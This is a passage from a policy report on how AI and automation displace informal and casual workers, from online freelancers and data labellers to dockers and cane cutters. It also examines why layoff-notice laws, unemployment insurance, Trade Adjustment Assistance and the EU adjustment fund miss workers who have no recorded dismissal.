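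The design depends on soil affecting women's work only through tillage. If loamy land also led farmers to grow crops that need less weeding, the estimate would be too high. Still, the weeding result fits the explanation well, and a general shift of women out of farming would not by itself produce a larger fall on loamy land.

Casual dockers, cane cutters and cotton pickers went through similar changes.

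### Online freelancers and data labellers

Generative AI has directly affected one group of own-account workers, online freelancers. They write, translate, design and code for clients who are often abroad, and many work without registration or social insurance. On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for such work, the clients are mostly in rich countries and the freelancers mostly in poorer ones. India supplies 28 per cent of the freelancers, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

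Early studies found modest losses for freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which freelancers in writing services exposed to AI had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and 5 per cent lower monthly earnings after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less. Other research in the review found that demand for writing and translation fell faster than freelancers left the market, so those who stayed faced more competition for each job.

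The World Bank cites a large freelance platform that reported a 39 per cent fall in 2025 in jobs outsourced to developing countries, with the losses concentrated in work that AI can easily replace. This figure is a simple before-and-after change, so it may include clients who left for other reasons. The Bank also cites studies that found no effect on outsourcing, or a positive one. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compared job postings from the first halves of 2025 and 2026 and found a sharp decline in content writing. It concluded that replacement by AI explains only part of the change, because specialised technical and production work held up better and some clients now ask for AI skills.

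An occupation's average vulnerability to automation can hide the risk to workers who sell a single task. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, gave freelance writing a vulnerability score of 0.05 because much of the work depends on context and on dealing with clients. But individual tasks scored as high as 0.91 for automation, and proofreading was among the work at risk. If proofreading is automated, a salaried editor may move to other work, while a freelancer who sells only proofreading loses her income.

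Many freelancers use the AI tools that compete with them. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 fell into both groups. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. AI lets freelancers work faster, but clients can also use it themselves and may no longer need to hire anyone. The interviews show why higher productivity need not raise a freelancer's pay, but 30 are too few to show how common this is.

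AI has also created work for informal and casual workers, such as labelling images and text to train AI models. The World Bank reports that some data labellers in Kenya earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. This work may not last, since developers increasingly use AI models to label data.

The gains for small traders are uneven too. The World Bank describes a trial in Kenya in which small business owners received advice from an AI assistant over WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those who were struggling did worse, mainly because they followed generic advice that did not suit their business. AI can reduce an informal worker's income without doing any of her tasks if a stronger trader uses the gain to win her customers.

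### Drivers and driverless taxis

Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in cities in the United States and China. The best-known dispute over them so far arose in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu was running several hundred in 2024. A local taxi firm asked the authorities to restrict them, saying its drivers' incomes had fallen.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in Wuhan drivers' takings the driverless cars caused, because drivers could have been losing fares to the cars and to new drivers at the same time. China had about 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, Reuters reported at the time. Some of the newcomers had lost other work. Several Chinese cities had already warned that their ride-hailing markets were full.

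Low pay will probably delay driverless taxis in poorer cities. Baidu put the price of its 2024 model at about $28,000, which is ten years' earnings for a driver who makes $230 a month. Charging, repairs and the staff who monitor the cars remotely add to that. But many rickshaw and taxi drivers rent their vehicles by the day, and they could lose them without notice once the price of driverless cars falls far enough.

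### Domestic workers and household robots

Robot vacuum cleaners are common in richer homes, but they do only one task. General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. In April 2025 the US company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though they did not do so reliably. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned to deliver the first ones to US homes in 2026. The company offered to have a human operator guide Neo remotely through chores it had not learned.

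Most domestic workers cost their employers less than a machine would. A household that pays a cleaner $150 a month has no financial reason to spend $499 on a machine that can do less. The work also varies from room to room, and much of it involves children or frail people, which makes mistakes dangerous. Households in rich countries, where an hour of cleaning is expensive, are the most likely early buyers.

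Domestic workers would probably lose hours first. A family with a capable machine might keep its cleaner but ask her to come once a week instead of three times. Like the porter who turned to selling phone cards, she would still count as employed. Domestic workers could also lose work indirectly, and much sooner, if the office workers who employ them lose their jobs and cut back on help at home.

### When robots replace formal workers

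*The Impact of Robots in Latin America* (2023), by Irene Brambilla and colleagues, provides the main evidence on the indirect channel. It covers Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the region's largest users of industrial robots, from 2004 to 2016. The study measured each district's exposure to robots by which industries employed its workers at the start and how fast those industries later installed robots. A district that depended on car plants therefore counted as more exposed than one that depended on food processing, where robots were rarer.

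Unemployment and informality rose in districts more exposed to robots, relative to less exposed districts. Robots mainly replaced formal salaried jobs, and young and semi-skilled workers lost the most. Informal work absorbed part of the loss, which kept unemployment from rising further.

The study compares districts, so it can't show whether robots raised or lowered national employment. Cheaper cars might create jobs everywhere, including in districts with no robots. But the study does show that a local factory's losses reach the informal economy around it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that each additional robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In Latin America, where informal work is easier to enter and unemployment benefits are rarer, more of the damage takes the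 form of worse jobs.

Robots can also reduce employment in other countries. Marius Faber found in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) that the spread of robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico whose exports competed with those robots.

In Indonesia, by contrast, Massimiliano Calì and Giorgio Presidente found that automation raised both productivity and employment in factories. Their *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country* (2021) covers 2008 to 2015, when robot use was growing fast from a low level. The gains were largest where there were few robots, and shrank as robots became more common.

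The findings from Indonesia and Latin America can both be right. A factory that automates early can lower its prices, win orders and hire, while rival firms shrink. The Indonesian survey covers only plants with at least 20 workers, so it misses small workshops that lose customers to those plants. Brambilla and colleagues used household data, which include informal workers. The Latin American design is therefore better for studying what happens to informal workers, though its results may not apply to a country that is still gaining factory jobs.

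Generative AI may affect informal workers in the same way, by closing off office jobs. A study of online vacancies cited by the World Bank found that ChatGPT's release reduced postings for replaceable work in high-income countries, but had only small and statistically uncertain effects elsewhere. In South Asia, however, monthly postings fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace, and employers cut entry-level hiring most. A graduate who would have joined a call centre may end up selling phone accessories instead, adding to the number of street sellers without having lost a job. Gmyrek and colleagues note that clerical work has also been an important way for women to enter formal employment.

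### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

Montes-Rojas and colleagues modelled how the indirect channel might operate in a typical Latin American economy where half of all labour is informal. In the model, formal firms produce goods using machinery, workers and imported AI, while informal workers provide services using labour alone. People move freely between the two sectors until wages are equal.

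The result depends mostly on how easily firms can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the model, the amount of AI that firms use per worker, M/L, depends on the wage W and the price of AI, p:

$$\frac{M}{L} = c\left(\frac{W}{p}\right)^{\sigma}$$

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers (σ) is 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI leads firms to use about 1.5 per cent more AI per worker, if wages stay the same. If σ is 0.8, they use only about 0.8 per cent more. When σ is below 1, AI and workers are complements, meaning that cheaper AI makes firms want more of both.

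Cheaper AI leads firms to replace some formal workers, but it also lowers their costs, so they produce more, invest in more machinery and need more staff. If the rest of the economy stood still, cheaper AI would reduce formal employment once σ passed 1. In the full model, the threshold is about 1.35, because growth in output and investment offsets some of the job losses. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if consumers switch easily between formal goods and informal services. If consumers want the two together, formal hiring responds more weakly and can fall even at lower values of σ.

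The figures below show the effect of a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI. They are in thousandths, added up over 20 quarters:

| Outcome | AI replaces workers easily (σ = 1.5) | AI complements workers (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Informal work grows whether AI replaces workers or complements them. When AI replaces workers easily, people who lose formal jobs move into informal ones. When AI complements workers, incomes rise and households spend more on informal services, so more people work in them. Even then, informal employment grows more than formal employment, so the informal share of jobs rises slightly. A rising informal share therefore doesn't prove that AI is destroying formal jobs.

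The estimated effects are tiny because the price change in the economic model is tiny. The World Bank reports that the cost of output from an AI model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. The economic model approximates small changes around a starting point, so scaling up its results to match a fall that large would be unreliable. There is also no direct estimate of σ for AI and workers in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues used studies of exposure to infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6, which includes the turning point of 1.35.

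The model's assumptions also leave out much of the harm that informal workers might suffer. It has one household that supplies both kinds of labour and shares all income, so it cannot show formal workers gaining while informal ones lose. It has no unemployment, and a person who leaves a bank for a market stall earns the same wage as before. Its welfare figures are best left aside because they are hard to reconcile with the employment results. They show a negative contribution from informal labour income when AI complements workers, although informal employment and wages both rise.

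In the model, 10 per cent more informal workers produce only about 6.4 per cent more, so output per worker falls by about 3 per cent. The country as a whole is also richer, which raises prices for informal services and protects earnings from this crowding. But in a town where the main factory has just cut its staff, customers have less to spend, and the fruit seller faces both more competitors and lower demand. Brambilla and colleagues also found rising unemployment in such places, which the model cannot produce.

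In the model, also, only formal firms can use AI, so it leaves out work that informal workers lose directly to automation. For example, it doesn't cover a freelance translator in Nairobi losing clients to a chatbot or a weeder losing a season's work to a tractor.

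## Why do programmes for displaced workers miss them?

Governments run transition programmes, which support workers whose jobs disappear because of technology, trade or policy. Nearly all of these programmes start from a recorded dismissal, but nobody dismissed the translator or the weeder. Some start only when a firm lets dozens or hundreds of people go at about the same time.

Informal workers usually lose income without being formally dismissed. A foreman picks twelve men at the gate instead of twenty, or a contractor lowers the rate per shirt. The worker gets no letter, and there is often no clear date when she lost her job. She may work for months at lower earnings before she gives up.

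Suppose two women live in Fresno, California. One is a payroll clerk at a company with 300 staff. The other works at home for a labelling firm, marking the names, dates and totals on scanned timesheets so that a developer can train software to read them. The firm pays her by the page as an independent contractor, and she earns about $1,600 a month. Once the software is good enough, the clerk's company buys it and lays off 60 office staff, including her. The labeller gets less work, and her pay falls to $1,100 the next month, then $600, then $250.

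### Notice of mass layoffs

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act makes large US employers give written warning before a mass layoff or closure. Some states have stricter versions:

| Law | Smallest employer covered | Job losses that usually trigger notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100 employees | 50 at one site and, unless the site closes, a third of its staff | 60 days |
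| California | 75 employees, including part-timers | 50 within 30 days | 60 days |
| New York | 50 full-time employees | 25 within 30 days and, unless the site closes, a third of its staff | 90 days |

The main benefit of advance notice is time. In California, the employer must also notify the state employment department and the local workforce board, which can offer help before the jobs end. Under federal law, an employer that gives no notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, but for no more than half the days she had worked there, according to *SB 951 (Reyes)*, the California Legislature's analysis of a recent bill.

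The clerk gets 60 days' notice under California law. Federal law would not help her, because the 60 people being laid off are less than a third of the staff. If the company had let ten people go each month instead, she would have had no right to notice under either law.

A labeller working as a contractor gets no layoff notice, because the notice goes to employees and contractors do not count towards the thresholds that trigger it. New York's count is even narrower, since it mostly covers full-time staff at one site (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025).

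### Unemployment insurance

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance. To qualify, a worker generally must have enough recorded wages over roughly the past year, have lost their job through no fault of their own, and be available for a new one. Employers report wages every quarter, so the state agency can check most of a claim from its own files. In most states, a claimant can draw part of their old wage, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks.

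The agency has no wages on file for the labeller. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the firm can prove that she is independent, so she may well be legally entitled to benefits. But she would have to file a claim, produce her payment records and wait while the state investigated. The labelling firm would have good reason to contest the claim, because it could owe contributions for all its other labellers.

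Most states also pay a reduced benefit to employees whose hours fall, because a payslip shows how much they have lost. Unemployment insurance can therefore cover people who lose income without being dismissed, as long as there are wage records. The labeller has lost income in the same way but has no payslips to show how much.

In many poorer countries, the clerk would have little more support than the labeller. In Nairobi, where firms also hire data labellers, Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 would entitle the clerk to a month's notice of redundancy and at least 15 days' pay for each year of service. A labeller working as a contractor would be entitled to neither.

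### Trade Adjustment Assistance

For decades, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the main US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It offered retraining, help with job searches and income support that continued after unemployment insurance ran out.

Workers, their union, their employer or a state agency filed a petition for a group of workers at one firm. The Department of Labor investigated whether imports or a move abroad had contributed to the job losses, and certified the group if they had. Each member then had to show that the firm had laid her off or was about to. To get income support, she also needed at least 26 weeks' work at the firm in the previous year and a right to unemployment insurance. Workers who did not qualify for unemployment insurance therefore could not get the income support either.

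The US Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and certified no new groups of workers since 1 July 2022. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) reports 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that officials could no longer investigate. Thousands of people in groups that were already certified also lost their eligibility because their employers had not laid them off by the cut-off date. They included about 1,925 formal employees of Electrolux in Tennessee.

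TAA would not have helped the clerk even when it was open, because it covered jobs lost to foreign trade and she lost hers to software. If her company had moved the payroll work abroad, she might have qualified, depending on the rules in force that year. The labeller would still have had no employer to be laid off by. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill to revive the programme, would let a single worker file a petition, but only as a member of a group of workers.

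### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF) comes closer to reaching the labeller. Its rules name automation as a cause of job loss, and it is open to some self-employed people. The process, set out in the European Commission's *Frequently asked questions European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)* (2021), runs as follows:

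1. At least 200 people lose their work within four months at one company and its suppliers, or across several companies in one region. For companies in a single sector, usually in one region or two neighbouring ones, the period is six months.
2. The national government decides whether to apply. Workers, unions and local authorities can press it to, but they cannot apply themselves.
3. Officials put a date on each loss. The date can be the employer's notice to the authorities, the dismissal letter, the last day at work or the end of an agency assignment. For a self-employed person, it is the day her activity ceased under national law.
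4. The Commission assesses the application, and the European Parliament and the Council approve the money.
5. The government provides training, job-search help, allowances or up to €22,000 towards starting a business. The fund cannot pay unemployment benefit.

Suppose the two women live in Zaragoza, Spain, instead of Fresno. The clerk's company has dismissed only 60 people, so the Spanish government would have to find about 140 more job losses in the region or sector, or argue for an exception. If it succeeded, the clerk's dismissal letter would be the only other evidence she needed.

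The labeller could also qualify, but only if she were registered as self-employed, formally closed her business within the right months, and worked in a sector for which Spain had applied. The Commission gives the example of a gardener or window-cleaner who works full time for a company that shuts down. If she never registered, she has no formal closure date, and if she still labels a few pages a week for $250 a month, her activity has not ceased.

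Few workers of any kind have used the fund recently. Between May 2021 and the end of 2024, seven countries submitted 18 applications covering 10,825 workers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025). None of the applications gave automation as the main cause, although one involved a paper industry that was losing customers to digital media. In the seven completed cases, 1,904 people received help and about half found work again. Of the 645 who answered a survey, 89 per cent had held permanent contracts and 11 per cent temporary ones. These shares are rough because only about a third of those helped replied.

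Some governments told the Commission that 200 job losses was still too high a threshold, and many found the procedure too long. Large restructurings in Europe have taken an average of about 387 days over the past decade, so many of the job losses fall outside the fund's time limit of four or six months. After the low take-up of 2021–23, the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices.

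Since May 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) has extended the fund to people who are about to lose their jobs. Any type of employment contract qualifies, including short ones, but the employer must first have told workers' representatives in writing how many people it plans to dismiss, normally at least 200. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the employer must also ask for the money and pay the national share of the cost. Self-employed people cannot use this new route, although at least 40 per cent of the annual maximum is reserved for people who have already lost their jobs or businesses. The fund's current rules expire at the end of 2027.

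### Why officials want a recorded dismissal

When an employee is dismissed, the employer can confirm the date and reason to officials. In the United States, the employer also has a motive to dispute a false claim, because its contribution rate tends to rise when former staff draw benefits. When an online data labeller says she has lost work, officials have only her account. She might have chosen to take fewer batches or found better-paid work on another site. She may not know the cause herself, because she would get fewer batches whether she was losing work to software or to cheaper labellers abroad.

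The fear of false claims has some basis. In 2020 the US government created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others outside ordinary insurance, and at first let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. Congress began requiring proof of past work at the end of that year. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion. But criminals using stolen identities committed much of it, so it is better evidence of the danger of paying people without checking who they are than of street sellers and freelancers exaggerating their losses.

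People who have paid contributions also expect to come first. If the labeller could draw the same benefit without contributing, the clerk might reasonably ask why she had paid in. This is a good argument for limiting what unemployment insurance pays to non-contributors, but it does not apply to TAA or the EGF, which are financed from general budgets, not from contributions like the clerk's.

Another reason for the EGF's threshold of 200 is that the fund's designers meant it for shocks too big for national services. The Commission treats help for everyone else as the ordinary work of public employment offices. That makes sense for a dismissed clerk, who can take her papers to the employment office, but it leaves the labeller to a national system that has no record of her either.

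The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund (EGF) covers registered self-employed people, which shows that proof of lost work does not have to come from an employer. A data labeller paid through a website may have a better record of her falling income than many small shopkeepers do. A porter paid in cash has no such record, so only a benefit that requires no employment record would reach him.

### Laws that count AI job losses

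New York was the first state to ask about AI in its layoff notices. Since March 2025, employers filing these notices have had to state whether automation or other new technology contributed to the layoffs and, if it did, name the technology. After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had reported technology as a factor, according to the National Law Review.

Employers cite AI more readily elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). AI accounted for 21 per cent of all the cuts the firm counted. This count and New York's cover different areas and years, and some companies may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.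 Still, the firm's count is large enough that New York's zero looks more like under-reporting than an absence of AI layoffs.

Connecticut introduced a similar rule on 1 October 2026, but only for employers covered by the federal notice law. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. Employers will have to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will have to publish quarterly totals. The law leaves the size thresholds unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

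Earlier versions of the bill were broader. In June it would have applied once 25 workers were displaced, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). A version reviewed by another California Assembly committee would also have required firms to report when they permanently stopped hiring or contracting for an occupation because of AI. Such a rule could put the end of a labelling contract on record, but not the number of people who had done the labelling.

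US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. It would require federal agencies, listed companies and some private ones to report every quarter on AI-related layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled posts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Counting unfilled posts would pick up jobs that disappear without a dismissal, which layoff notices miss, but the reports would still leave out informal work outside these organisations.

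| Source of data | Who supplies it | The clerk's loss | The labeller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State layoff notices | Employers above the size limits | Recorded, if the employer admits the cause | Not recorded |
| Clarity Act (still a bill) | Federal agencies and larger companies | Recorded, if her employer has to report | Not recorded as a layoff |
| Challenger's count | Employers' announcements | Recorded, if announced | Not recorded |
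| Household surveys | Workers and their families | Can be recorded | Can be recorded, with the right questions |

Household surveys are more promising than employer surveys for reaching informal workers, because interviewers contact people through their homes. In March 2026 a group of senators asked for questions about AI in several national surveys, including the monthly Current Population Survey of US households, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). The senators also wanted the questions in a survey of job openings and layoffs, but employers answer that one.

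A survey question about whether AI had cost someone her job would miss the labeller, who still has a little work. Interviewers would identify her if they asked whether she had lost clients, hours or pay over the past year, and why, although she might be guessing at the reason. A US survey would not include labellers in Kenya or the Philippines, even if software from a US company had replaced them.

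## What happened to casual workers in past automation transitions?

Casual workers lost work to machines many times in the twentieth century, and a few groups won compensation. Dockers did best. When containers arrived, British dockers got severance pay, and some American dockers got guaranteed wages and early pensions. Cotton pickers in the US South got nothing when machines took over the harvest. The dockers had a register and a strong union before the machines came, but that may not fully explain the difference. In Brazil, India and Colombia, registered workers sometimes got very little, and unregistered ones sometimes won regular pay.

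### Britain's dock register

Before the Second World War, foremen hired most British dockers by the half-day from a crowd at the dock gate. The National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, put these men on a register. In the ports it covered, only registered dockers could handle cargo, and an employer who used anyone else without permission committed a crime. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer members controlled the register and made the final decisions on discipline. A registered docker who reported for work and found none received fall-back pay. Registered dockers remained casual workers, though, until the government amended the Scheme in 1967, according to the Bristol Radical History Group.

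Containers spread through British ports from the late 1960s. A crane could lift in one move what a gang of men had spent hours carrying piece by piece, so ports needed far fewer dockers. The Scheme effectively ruled out compulsory redundancy, so employers had to pay dockers to leave. The payments began in 1969, and Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament, gives figures for each year, including these:

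| Year | Dockers who took severance | Total paid (£ million) | Average payment (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 3,006 | 5.1 | 1,700 |
| 1972 | 7,647 | 22.5 | 2,900 |
| 1981 | 4,785 | 68.0 | 14,200 |
| 1986 | 1,353 | 37.4 | 27,600 |

From 1969 to 1987, about 43,800 dockers left with payments totalling £372 million. Prices rose between five and six times over those years, and the average payment almost tripled in real terms. Port employers at first covered the cost through a charge on registered dockers' wages (Hansard, 1981). A special scheme in 1982 gave every docker who left £3,000 plus a sum for each year of service, up to 15 years (Hansard, 1982). The government later paid 100 per cent of the cost in 1985–86, 75 per cent the next year and 50 per cent the year after, according to a Treasury note published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

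The Scheme protected dockers only in particular ports, and cargo could go elsewhere. Felixstowe and Dover were outside the Scheme because it covered only ports that had mattered for cargo just after the war. Firms also moved the packing and unpacking of containers to inland sites, where they could hire people who were not on the register. The Spectator (1974) reported that dockers wanted the Scheme extended to these places, but that never happened on any scale.

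In the ten years to 1989, the register of dockers under the National Dock Labour Scheme shrank from 27,000 men to 9,400. The employment secretary, Norman Fowler, told Parliament that the Scheme was driving away investment and added about 20 per cent to labour costs (Hansard, 1989). His opponent Michael Meacher replied that productivity in the Scheme's ports had risen by 700 per cent in 20 years, and that the Scheme accounted for only 1½p of the £7 to £15 that ports charged per tonne. These figures do little to explain why the jobs disappeared, but employment in other ports gives some indication. Ports outside the Scheme had increased their employment by a third to about 4,000, a gain of roughly 1,000 jobs, while the register lost 17,600. Some cargo certainly moved to those ports, but most of the lost jobs did not.

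Parliament abolished the Scheme in July 1989, despite strikes. Dockers with 15 years' service who lost their jobs could claim up to £35,000, half from the government and half from the employer. By 13 October, 3,938 of the 9,221 men still on the register had been made redundant, and the government had paid out £78.8 million, according to Hansard (1989). Fowler had assured Parliament that casual work would not return, pointing out that it barely existed at Felixstowe or Dover. But in London, some redundant dockers returned to the port as temporary workers, with less security than before.

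### Three classes of docker on the US West Coast

Dockers on the US West Coast had controlled hiring through a union hall since a strike in 1934. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, agreed to let employers use new machines, bigger loads and smaller gangs in exchange for a fund. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required employers to pay in $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already put aside, for a total of $29 million.

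The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed dockers a minimum number of paid hours a week. The guarantee applied only if hours fell because of the new methods, so a docker who lost hours in a trade slump could not claim it. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s, helped by the war in Vietnam, that dockers hardly needed the guarantee, and the pensions mattered more.

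Only "present fully registered" men, known as A-men, qualified. About 2,000 partly registered B-men ranked below them and took the jobs that A-men left unfilled, and about 10,000 casuals had no registration at all. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) shows that the union and the employers created the B class in 1958–59, while they were negotiating over mechanisation, because they expected to need fewer men later but more in the meantime. San Francisco took on 743 B-men, about 60 per cent of them young black men. A B-man had to be available for work on at least 70 per cent of days, even when there was none, and he could not join the union.

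B-men therefore had no vote on the agreement, which the A-men ratified by 7,882 to 3,695. They did most of the work in ships' holds, where the new rules made the most difference. Lim argues that employers raised productivity by overloading slings and cutting gangs before they had bought much machinery. If so, B-men's harder work helped fund the A-men's pensions. In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 San Francisco B-men from the register, and the men spent 18 years trying to clear their names. Lim's account relies heavily on their testimony and is openly sympathetic to them, but the text of the 1960 agreement confirms that the fund was for A-men only.

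Some A-men also thought the deal was poor. Los Angeles dockers voted it down by 1,864 to 1,065. Max Kossoris, the government economist the employers brought in to measure productivity, thought the wage rise was so small that the dockers were in effect paying the $5 million a year themselves.

### The Dock Work Convention

The ILO drew up an international standard for this kind of deal in 1973. The International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning the social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling* (1973), or Convention No. 137, requires states that ratify it to do the following:

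- keep registers of dockworkers and give registered men priority for dock work;
- assure dockworkers a minimum period of work or a minimum income;
- review the size of the registers from time to time, and take steps to limit the harm to dockworkers when a register has to shrink.

The convention lets the minimum work or income vary with the economic and social situation of the country and the port, and states can carry out its rules through collective agreements instead of laws. It applies only to people who are regularly available for dock work and earn most of their annual income from it. Someone who worked on the docks for only a few weeks in the busy season had no claim under it, so it would have left out many of the West Coast's 10,000 casuals.

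Twenty-five states have ratified the convention, 21 of them by 1983, according to the Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling*. The last three were Mauritius, Nigeria and Russia in 2003–04. The Netherlands withdrew in 2006. Rodríguez Ramos (2019) points out in *Convenio sobre el trabajo portuario* that Belgium, Germany and Denmark, which have some of northern Europe's main ports, never joined. She attributes the low number of ratifications mainly to the text, which became outdated as shipping changed. Dock registers have also conflicted with European Union rules on free competition between firms. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain for making cargo companies hire through a registered pool.

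Britain and the United States have not ratified the convention either. The two best-known dock settlements therefore did not depend on it, and Britain could abolish its register of dockworkers without violating it.

### Cotton pickers in the US South

Sharecroppers in the US South farmed a landlord's plot for a share of the crop, often half. At harvest, landlords also hired casual pickers and paid them by weight. Many sharecroppers and pickers were black, and few could vote.

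The first large losses came before there was a practical cotton-picking machine. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton. Whatley argues in *Labor for the Picking* that the payments made land more valuable but did not guarantee tenants a share of the gain. The payments also made it easier for landlords to do without tenants. Landlords had kept families on the land all year partly to be sure of having enough workers at harvest, and with less cotton to pick and many people out of work, they no longer needed to. They replaced tenants and mules with tractors and day labourers, a change the federal payments helped fund.

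Black and white sharecroppers in Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934 to demand a share of federal farm payments and an end to evictions. Landlords responded by evicting members, whom the 1935 labour relations law did not protect. When the government tried to send tenants their share directly, landlords could keep the money by turning tenants into wage labourers.

Mechanical cotton pickers came into wide use after the Second World War, harvesting less than a tenth of the US crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. Scholars disagree about how many people the machines pushed out. Neil Fligstein's *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* describes machines replacing labourers in the cotton fields from 1930 on, while factories in the North and West offered work. Holley's *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000)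 argues that in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi the labourers left first, for better jobs, and that farmers bought machines because they could not find people to pick the cotton.

The disagreement matters because a worker who leaves for a better job needs no compensation. Pickers' wages are one way to test it, since they should rise before the machines arrive if workers are scarce and fall if machines are replacing them. Many economic historians think both happened, with factory jobs drawing people away in the 1940s and machines pushing out many of the rest in the 1950s. If so, the people who had stayed longest, often because they were older or had less schooling, suffered most.

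Nobody compensated these workers for losing their work. The 1935 exclusion kept them out of unemployment insurance, and by the time Congress eased it in 1976, very little hand-picking was left. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that Southern politicians dropped their resistance to federal welfare because machines had made dependent workers less useful to planters.

### Cane cutters in São Paulo

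Cane cutters in Brazil traditionally worked in fields that had been burned the night before, because fire clears the sharp leaves and makes cutting by hand much faster. The smoke harms people in nearby towns. The state of São Paulo passed a law in 2002 to phase out burning by 2031, and in 2007 the state government and the sugar producers signed a protocol to finish by 2017. The cutters' unions were not a party to it. Unburned cane is slow and expensive to cut by hand, so the producers mechanised the harvest. *Income strategies of migrant workers and the mechanization of the sugarcane harvest* reports that one harvester replaces 80 workers on average.

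The number of sugarcane cutters in the state fell from 158,000 in 2006 to 140,000 within a few years, according to industry figures in the Manitoba Co-operator's *Mechanical sugar harvest increases unemployment in Brazil*. Mechanical harvesting created jobs for drivers, mechanics and office staff, but fewer than the number of cutting jobs lost.

In 2009 the producers' association, UNICA, started a retraining project called RenovAção with Feraesp, the state's largest union federation of cane cutters. The Inter-American Development Bank supported it, and makers of farm machinery and chemicals sponsored it. It aimed to train up to 7,000 people a year, according to PR Newswire's *Solidaridad Network joins Brazilian sugarcane industry in retraining sugarcane cutters*. Even at that rate, training the remaining 140,000 cutters would have taken 20 years, and under the protocol they had only until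 2017. About 88 harvesters replaced as many cutters as the project aimed to train in a year. Some of the places also went to people in mill towns who had never cut cane.

UNICA's director still spoke of the project's great impact in Editora Gazeta's *Anuário Brasileiro da Cana-de-açúcar 2016* (2016). After the protocol had ended, the state's Instituto de Economia Agrícola (2020) suggested a possible rule on retraining displaced cutters in its account of the 2018–19 harvest, but a binding rule would have been more useful ten years earlier.

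Unemployment across 393 cane-growing municipalities fell by about 24 per cent from its initial level after the burning ban, according to a study by Francisco Costa, Luis Lima Filho and Leticia Nunes reported in ovr.news' *São Paulo’s Cane Law Boosts Jobs and Income* (2026). The towns probably did benefit. But about 70 per cent of the cutters came from other states, and a cutter who stays at home in Paraíba, in the poor north-east, because the mills no longer hire him does not count as unemployed in São Paulo. The research on migrants from Paraíba found that they needed other work away from home, in farming, factories, construction or selling clothes.

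Many of the cutters had formal contracts, but these were not enough to protect their jobs because they lasted only one season. A mill that had bought harvesters could hire fewer cutters the next year without dismissing anyone.

### Sewer workers in India

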